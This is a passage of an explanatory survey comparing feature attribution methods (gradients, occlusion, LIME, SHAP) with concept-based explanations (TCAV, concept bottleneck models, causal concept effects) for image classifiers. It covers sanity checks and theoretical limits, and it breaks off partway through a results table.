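# Concept-level and feature-level explanations of neural networks, and whether they can be combined

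## Explaining a prediction by its inputs or by concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It does this with millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the network labelled a particular photograph "zebra". Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such predictions, and most of its methods use either input features or concepts. Feature attribution scores each input feature, meaning a raw part of the input such as a pixel, an image patch or a word, by how much it contributed to the prediction. Concept-based explanation estimates how much the prediction depended on properties that a person can name, such as stripes, wing colour or work experience.

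A feature attribution for an image is usually a heatmap drawn over it. The heatmap can show that the evidence for "zebra" lies on the animal's flank, but not whether the network responded there to the stripes, the colours or the outline of the body. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that pixel weights express only which parts of one image mattered, while people reason by grouping similar examples. A concept explanation can name the stripes, but stripes and savannah grass tend to appear in the same photographs, so a method can credit one when the network relies on the other.

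### Where each kind of explanation attaches

Suppose an analyst cuts the network in two at some inner layer. The first part, h, takes the input x and computes a list of numbers, the activations h(x). The second part, the head g, computes the output from those numbers alone:

f(x) = g(h(x))

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to describe a wide range of concept methods in one notation. The analyst chooses the layer at which to split the network, and each layer gives a different h and g. The paper defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between express the degree to which it is present.

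Feature attribution relates the output to parts of the input x, and doesn't need the network to be split into h and g. Concept methods use the activations h(x). Some search a trained network's activations for a direction that represents a concept, then measure how g's output changes along it. Others build the network so that each number in h(x) represents a concept. Below, fₖ(x) is the network's score for class k, and gₖ is the head's score for that class.

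### Scoring the parts of an input

The cheapest route uses the gradient, the list of slopes that give how fast the class score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The attribution for pixel i is the size of its slope:

aᵢ = |∂fₖ(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate this with a linear model. If the score were 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the first pixel would count six times as much as the second. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. One backward pass computes the whole map. The maps carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used them to produce bounding boxes for a 2013 object localisation contest and got 46.4% error with a network trained only on image labels, while the winner got 29.9%. But the gradient describes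 only the effect of tiny changes, so where the score has levelled off, an essential part of the image can have a gradient near zero.

Deletion avoids that problem by making a large change. The analyst covers a region R and records how far the score falls:

a(R) = fₖ(x) − fₖ(x with R covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs in this way. When the square hid the dog's face in a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The size of the square affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. It also found regions whose removal raised the score, perhaps because they held evidence for a competing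 class.

The third route fits a simple model to many perturbed copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes copies in which a random selection of these parts is missing. It runs the original model on every copy. Then it fits a linear model s that predicts the original model's output from a list of which parts are present, by minimising

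Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − s(z′))² + Ω(s)

Here z is a perturbed copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and Ω(s) is a penalty that limits the number of parts in the explanation. The weights of s are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When 27 graduate students saw only the classifier's predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. LIME only marked patches of the photographs, so the students had to name what the patches showed. Naming it is easy when a patch contains one obvious thing, but it can be impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example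 of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches explains that prediction, because the tint is in all of them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME belongs to a family of methods that share one form, a baseline plus one contribution for each part. Only one member of the family meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output. A missing part must get zero. And if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its score must not fall. The solution is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games:

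φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of parts, the sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes part i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the parts in S are known. The formula gives the average change in v from adding part i, taken over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time.

In an invented example, a sentiment model reads the phrase "not good". Its expected output is 0.5 with neither word known, 0.9 with only "good" known, 0.4 with only "not" known, and 0.2 with both known. "Good" adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.1. "Not" adds −0.1 if it comes first and −0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.4. The baseline and the two contributions sum to the output (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2). Computing Shapley values exactly requires every subset of parts,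 and the number of subsets doubles with each part added, so in practice people estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee's estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

Image patches can't capture a sepia tint, but a person can name the tint and collect examples of it. That is enough for the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To study stripes, the user gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then passes both sets through h. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations, and the concept vector v is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The concept need not be one of the network's classes or appear in its training labels. In a test on the class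 "dumbbell", 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough to identify "arms" as the most important of the concepts tried.

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, asks what a small step along v does to the class score. For one image the sensitivity is

Sₖ(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

This is a gradient again, taken with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. Suppose the layer has just two activations, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1) and the concept vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. It is positive, so for this photograph a small step in the direction of stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that holds:

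TCAV = (images of class k with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

If 70 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.7.

Only the sign of each sensitivity affects this number, so 0.004 counts as much as 0.4, and 70% does not mean that stripes account for 70% of the zebra score. A high score is also not evidence by itself, because a random set of images yields a vector too. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, each time against a different random set, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

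Among the results that survived, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but the concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. The network did often grade mild cases too high. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do so.

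### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the user that kind of access by changing the network itself. They train h to output a list of named concepts, and g receives only those concepts as input. Their model for knee X-rays first predicts ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then uses those values to predict how severe the arthritis is. A second model identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

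Correcting a concept is then simple. If h predicts a bone spur but the radiologist sees that it is an artefact of the image, she overwrites that value and g recomputes the grade with the other nine values unchanged. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the true ones from the dataset's annotations. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Using a bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. On knees, the best version did slightly better than an ordinary network, and on birds it misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

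The larger burden is labeling, because someone has to annotate the training data with every concept. A second problem is leakage, where a concept's predicted value carries information about the class that the concept's name does not cover. For example, a value of 0.63 for "bone spur" might encode something else about the knee. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage undermines both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of corrections. Proposed remedies include training h and g separately and forcing each concept value to be yes or no. In a related failure, Koh and colleagues found that when they gave concept accuracy too little weight in training, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the model's predictions slightly worse.

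Correcting a concept also changes it only inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Because the head can still use swelling as a clue, correcting a wrong value for it can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling itself would not treat the arthritis.

### Who supplies the concepts, and how much an explanation covers

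Both methods above need a person to name the concepts in advance and provide labelled examples. Other methods discover concepts without labels. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one that splits images of a single class into segments at several scales and clusters the segments. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and a person has to decide what it shows. Still other methods learn a set of directions from which a layer's activations can be rebuilt, and treat each direction as a concept.

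Discovery can find concepts that no user would have thought to test. But *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that a discovered concept may be important to the model and mean nothing to a person. Named concepts have the opposite problem, since the network may never have learned them cleanly. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read bird attributes from an ordinary network, the classifiers got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a bottleneck model. Label-free bottleneck models fall between the two approaches. A language model proposes the names, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, replaces the human annotator. Whether concepts are discovered or named, the list may be incomplete, and a set of relevant concepts can still fail to account for the output.

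Explanations also differ in scope. A heatmap, a LIME explanation or a set of Shapley values is local, meaning that it explains one prediction. A TCAV score is global because it covers a whole class. Concept explanations can also be local, since the sensitivity Sₖ(x) applies to a single photograph. TCAV becomes global only by counting how many photographs in the class have positive sensitivity. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against moving freely between local and global explanations, because what matters to a model in general may be irrelevant to a given case, and vice versa.

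### Two meanings of "feature"

Recent work on language models uses the word "feature" differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), researchers who study the inner workings of networks use it sometimes for a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses in that field, all for internal parts of the model. The dominant one refers to directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters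 to mid-2024.

In that literature, a direction that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is a "feature". It is much closer to a discovered concept than to a pixel or a word. Below, "feature" on its own means a raw part of the input, and "dictionary unit" means a learned direction.

### What makes an explanation right

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the more plausible-looking explanations, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with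 the model's computation. So neither users' approval nor their performance measures faithfulness.

Erasure tests heatmaps more directly. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the prediction and removing the lowest-scoring parts should not. Ribeiro and colleagues instead tested LIME on classifiers that could use at most ten words for any text, and it recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They also hold that a model "interpretable by design" has to pass the same tests as any other. Leakage is a good reason to hold bottleneck models to this standard.

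A method that joins features and concepts can be judged by whether its explanations show where in the input the evidence lies, show what the network detected there, and are causally right. Heatmaps show the location, but TCAV scores do not. Concepts are better at showing what the network detected. Kim and colleagues found that people who looked at heatmaps did little better than chance at judging whether a network relied on a picture or its caption. The causal test is the hardest, since it asks whether the output would change if the named thing changed and everything else stayed the same. TCAV measures how the head responds to a step along a direction, but that direction comes from a separately trained classifier, and Lee and colleagues note that closely related classifiers may detect a mere correlation. If most of the striped things in the example photographs stood on grass, the "stripes"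 vector points partly towards grass, and a high score for stripes may be due to the grass.

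## A test with known answers, using images with captions on them

An explanation of a network is hard to check when nobody knows what the network relied on. Kim and colleagues therefore trained networks for which they could find this out. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, such as the word "cab" along the bottom of a photograph of a cab. They made four versions of the training set. In one, every caption matched its photograph. In the others, they replaced a fixed share of the captions, up to all of them, with random words such as "rabbit". They trained one network on each version, and each network could learn to recognise the picture, read the caption, or do both.

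Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to use the picture, and if accuracy dropped, it had depended on the caption. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, even the one trained with captions that were always right. For cucumbers the results varied, and the networks trained on noisier captions were more accurate on the uncaptioned photographs. The researchers call accuracy on these photographs an approximate ground truth. A network that had learned both cues could do well without captions and still follow the caption when it disagreed with the picture.

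They then computed TCAV scores for the picture and the caption. They derived the picture's concept vector from the class's photographs, and the caption's from captions on images whose other pixels they had shuffled. The scores tracked the ground truth. The picture concept scored high in every network for cabs, while for cucumbers its score rose with the caption noise, as accuracy did. The evidence is two plots covering four networks, so it supports the direction of the TCAV scores better than their size.

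### What people read from the heatmaps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same answer from heatmaps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used two of the networks, the one with fully reliable captions and the one with fully random captions, and made heatmaps with two methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Each worker did six tasks about a single network, one for each pairing of class and method. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, rated how important the picture and the caption were on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

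Workers who saw the heatmaps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs and the network with reliable captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not, so neither was consistently better.

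Even a correctly calculated heatmap can mislead in this way. Comparing a caption with a picture requires adding up the scores over each area, which people do badly by eye. Suppose a caption covers 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.02 each, and a cab covers 40,000 pixels with a score of 0.001 each. The caption is twenty times as bright, but its total is 20 and the cab's is 40. Integrated Gradients guarantees that the scores sum to the change in output from the blank image to the real one, but viewers cannot see that sum in the heatmap. Each heatmap also covers only one photograph, while the workers had to judge what the network relied on in general.

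The comparison favours TCAV in one respect. The experimenters gave TCAV the two concepts to compare and read its scores directly as numbers, whereas untrained people had to interpret the heatmaps. Adding up the Integrated Gradients scores separately inside and outside the caption area might have given a better result.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested, without human readers, whether heatmaps depend on the network at all. Their first check replaces the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, until none of the learned weights remain. If the heatmap looks the same before and after, it can't be showing what the network learned. The second check trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps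 with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and adds them up. Guided Backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures, but those pictures stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained network.

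Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods in the caption study, gave a mixed result. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of a large photograph classifier were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image's structure remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

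Two replies accepted that a heatmap should depend on the network but disputed the check that compares heatmaps from trained and untrained networks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the problem lay in the test images. When a photograph holds a single centred object, an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, as a trained one does, so two similar heatmaps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Heatmaps of the untrained network marked both objects, while those of the trained network marked only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version.

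Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the scoring and the procedure of the randomisation check. A method that outputs noise scores very well, because two noise images don't resemble each other. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the lower layers and g the upper ones, and h ignores a pixel, then no g can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must give that pixel a low score before and after g is randomised. They also covered parts of images to see how far the output changed. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. They also cite work in which Integrated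 Gradients passes the randomisation check when the signs of its scores are kept.

The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply once every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps didn't change even then. But the objection about test images still holds, and together the replies make the check a poor way to rank methods.

Researchers still ran the randomisation test in 2025 and 2026, but with more caution. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to show that the heatmaps of a new image classifier change when its layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an older network, VGG16, and found that the pixel rankings of one LRP variant hardly changed (a correlation of about 1.00), while SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, fell to roughly 0.5 for the same heatmaps. *Playing the network backward* (2026)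 dropped SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. The choice of measure also mattered in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested a network with built-in heatmaps. After randomisation, the highest-scoring tenth of image patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, even though the heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which on its own would look like a clear failure.

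*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the check as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. The check can catch a method that ignores the network, but a method that passes may still be useless for a given purpose. There is also no accepted test for choosing among the methods that pass. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven attribution methods on eight networks. Measures of localisation, robustness and complexity distinguished between the methods, but faithfulness correlation (FC) did not (p = 0.57).

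### A mathematical limit on attribution

Besides whether a heatmap depends on the network, a user may want to know what would happen if an input feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that a large family of methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting this.

The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output for some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the Shapley-value method, meet both conditions. The theorems also require that the model come from a class that contains functions with many bends, a condition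 neural networks easily meet, and that the baseline inputs extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

An invented lending model shows why the theorems hold. It adds up one term for each fact about the applicant, and t is the term for income. Completeness and linearity together fix the income score:

φ = t(applicant's income) − average of t over the baseline

Suppose t is 0.6 at the applicant's income and averages 0.2 over the baseline, so the score is 0.4. In one version of the model, t rises if she earns a little more. In another it falls, but t also changes at other incomes so that the average, and therefore the score, stays the same. A rich class of models contains both versions. Someone who sees only the score has to answer the same way for both when asked whether a raise would help. If they answer "yes" with probability q, they are right about the first model with probability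 q and the second with probability 1 − q. These success rates add up to 1, as they would if the person answered by tossing a coin.

This trick does not work on a straight line, because the line's value at one point and its average elsewhere determine its slope. So the theorems do not cover linear models. Very small changes are another exception, since the plain gradient, which is not a complete method, gives their direction.

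The result concerns the worst case. It shows that the scores can't rule out a misleading model, but not how often the networks people train are misleading. The paper recommends stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the loan, that means entering a higher income and seeing how the output changes.

Later work mostly made the limit more precise. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorems only show that linear explanations can't capture very complex models. It then proves that standard attribution fails even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated input features, and that scoring groups of features can avoid this failure. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an attribution for tabular data informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other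 inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, meaning a shallow tree or a function with low slopes and curvature. This suggests that an attribution should come with evidence about how smooth the model is.

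The theorems don't cover some newer methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores internal parts of language models, is neither complete nor linear, because it only compares scores with each other. Adding the same constant to every score changes only their sum. The theorems therefore don't prove that this method fails, but that doesn't show that its scores predict behaviour.

Feature rankings can also change when a model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of strongly correlated input features can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature all at once. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed this instability. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brings the reversals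 below 1%, but the averaged ranking contains ties and no longer describes any single model.

### The same scrutiny for concepts

The caption experiment was a favourable setting for TCAV because it used only two concepts, they were easy to tell apart, and the examples came from the same kind of images as the classes. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined concept explanations under more ordinary conditions and found three problems.

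The first is the choice of probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one network, a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple method that predicts the network's output from concept labels explained "hockey arena" by concepts including grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. A method that attaches concept names to single neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names on the two datasets. It named one neuron "pool table" on one dataset and "horse" on the other. The datasets differ a good deal. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

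TCAV was affected too. For 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, the two concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Both vectors still separated images with the concept from images without it well on both datasets, so good separation does not guarantee a stable direction. Even a much smaller difference in direction can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. In the zebra example above, the gradient (2, −1) and the stripes vector (0.6, 0.8) gave a sensitivity of 0.4. The vector (0.28, 0.96) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with that stripes vector, but gives a sensitivity of −0.4. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few labelled datasets are available.

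The second problem is that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. It makes little sense to say that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets if it is worse at recognising toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's activations and scored them by average precision, adjusted so that concepts and classes counted as equally rare. The median was 7.6% for the scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3%, against 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than the five most important concepts in its explanation, which ranged from toilet (39.9%) to screen door (9.6%). The adjustment makes the concept figures look especially low, because most bird attributes are far more common than any one species. The gap still suggests that some of these explanations include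 concepts that merely occur alongside what the network uses.

The third is how many concepts people can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 Mechanical Turk workers to mark the concepts present in an image and then pick the network's prediction from four classes.

| Explanation shown | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
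| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images, no concepts | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of the workers preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64. Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit, but they base this mainly on workers' preferences and on how many concepts workers overlooked. The workers' predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8. The last result in the table may be more troubling, because showing a few example images worked almost as well and took less time.

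### What a user can conclude

A heatmap could show a user of one of the networks trained on captioned images that both the caption and the cab affect the score, provided the heatmap method depends on the network's weights. She couldn't reliably tell by eye which mattered more, or learn from the scores alone what the network would do without the caption. TCAV could rank the two if she had thought of captions as a possible cue and had examples that resembled the network's own images. It wouldn't reveal a cue she hadn't thought to test or show where in a photograph the evidence lay.

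The ground truth in this experiment came from removing the captions and running the networks again, which is the kind of direct query that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends. Captions are easy to remove, but it is much harder to remove the stripes from a zebra, or the work experience from a job application, without changing anything else.

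## Coloured bars and the causal effect of a concept

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) compared a concept's TCAV score with the effect of changing the concept in the image. Each image contained one drawn bar, whose colour, unlike a zebra's stripes, is easy to change without altering the rest of the picture. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green.

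When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, the trained network ignored colour, and the TCAV score for colour was zero. The researchers then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data the network still ignored colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar. But the TCAV score for colour rose to 1.0, the highest possible.

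### How an ignored colour can get the top score

Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation between colour and class "probably" fooled TCAV. A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose the layer has two activations, one for orientation (−1 for horizontal, +1 for vertical) and one for colour (−1 for red, +1 for green). The score for "vertical" depends on orientation alone, so its gradient is (1, 0). Suppose also that the concept vector runs from the average red bar to the average green bar. Of the green bars, 90% are vertical and 10% horizontal, so their average orientation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and their average is (0.8, 1). The red bars average (−0.8, −1). This gives

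v = (0.8, 1) − (−0.8, −1) = (1.6, 2)

S = (1, 0) · (1.6, 2) = 1.6

The gradient is the same for every image, so every image has a sensitivity of 1.6 and the TCAV score is 1.0. Scaling the vector to length 1 lowers the sensitivity to about 0.62 but doesn't change its sign. The vector points partly towards "vertical" because most green bars are vertical, and the head responds to that part. Even if only 60% of horizontal bars were red and 60% of vertical bars green, the vector would be (0.4, 2), which is almost pure colour, and the score would still be 1.0.

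But TCAV normally takes its vector from a linear classifier, and that vector need not tilt this way. Colour alone separates the red bars from the green ones, so the classifier could learn the vector (0, 1), which gives a sensitivity of zero. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved when a tilt does occur for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Such a classifier uses a correlated property whenever that property also separates the nearest examples, even if the concept alone classifies everything correctly.

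In the calculation above, all the colours are equally strong, so the exceptional 10% of bars lie as close to the boundary as the others and prevent a tilt. The result changes if some bars are faintly coloured and all of these follow the majority pattern. With faint green bars at (1, 0.2) and faint red ones at (−1, −0.2), a boundary based on colour alone has a margin of 0.2. Tilting the vector to about (0.3, 0.95) widens the margin to 0.49. The sensitivity is then 0.3 for every image, and colour again scores 1.0.

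Researchers disagree about which kind of vector is better. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend the difference of averages, because a classifier's weights also respond to noise and unrelated signals. On three image sets in which they could add or remove the concept, the difference of averages lay closer to the true direction. In the bars example, however, the difference of averages goes wrong. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that such vectors overlap for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities. They add a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles, and the vectors still separate images with and without each concept almost as well. The penalty can only remove the influence of labelled concepts.

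Sensitivities can also mislead for reasons other than correlation. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained a network on photographs of dogs and cats with correct captions, so no dog appeared with the caption "cat". A step towards the "cat" caption should have lowered the score for "dog", but the sensitivity was positive for every test image.

### Setting a concept instead of observing it

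To define the effect that TCAV missed, Goyal and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a list of the variables in a process, with an equation that produces each one from its causes and some random noise. Their model of how images arise has two steps:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₘ) = q(ε₁)

x = r(C₀, C₁, …, Cₘ, ε₂)

The first equation samples all the concepts jointly, so they can be correlated. The second generates an image x from them. The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, and ε₂ accounts for whatever the concepts don't determine, such as the bar's exact position. The classifier then computes f(x), so a concept can affect the output only through the image.

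An intervention, written do(C₀ = a), runs the first equation as before, replaces C₀ with the value a, and then runs the second. For the bars, do(colour = green) draws an orientation and a colour as usual and then paints the bar green whatever colour was drawn. The causal concept effect is the difference between two such interventions, averaged over all the images the process can produce:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(x) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C₀ = 0)]

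Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. Without the two "do"s, the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that happen to lack it. For example, a perfect classifier would output 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones. In the 90% dataset, its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8. When we intervene on colour, half the bars are vertical whether they are painted green or red, so the causal effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The confounder is the rule the researchers used to match colours to orientations, since it influenced both.

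The effect also depends on r, the process that makes the images. For example, the same classifier can react differently to images made by pasting one cut-out car into many photographs than to photographs of streets where cars drive by.

### Measuring the effect with and without control of the images

When researchers control how the images are made, they can measure the effect exactly. For each test image they make a twin that differs only in the concept, run the classifier on both, and average the differences. For natural photographs nobody can make exact twins, so Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder to produce approximate ones. It consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Both also receive the image's class and concept labels, so the code ideally needs to carry only the rest.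 The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Draw a random code z and choose a class label.
2. Decode z twice with that class label, once with the concept present and once with it absent.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat for many codes and average the differences.

A second version starts from a real image. The encoder infers the image's code, the decoder rebuilds the image with the concept flipped, and the method compares the classifier's outputs for the real and generated images. This version works on a single image or a chosen group, such as the images the classifier gets wrong. In one face photograph, removing the eyeglasses lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. In that classifier's training data, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses.

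Goyal and colleagues tested both versions on bars, coloured handwritten digits, bathroom and shower scenes with an object pasted in, and faces classified as male or female. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class. The table gives some results for three of these datasets. "No intervention" is the difference calculated without the "do"s.

| Concept | Share of each class with it | Reference effect | Two generated images | Real image and generated twin | No intervention | TCAV |
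|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
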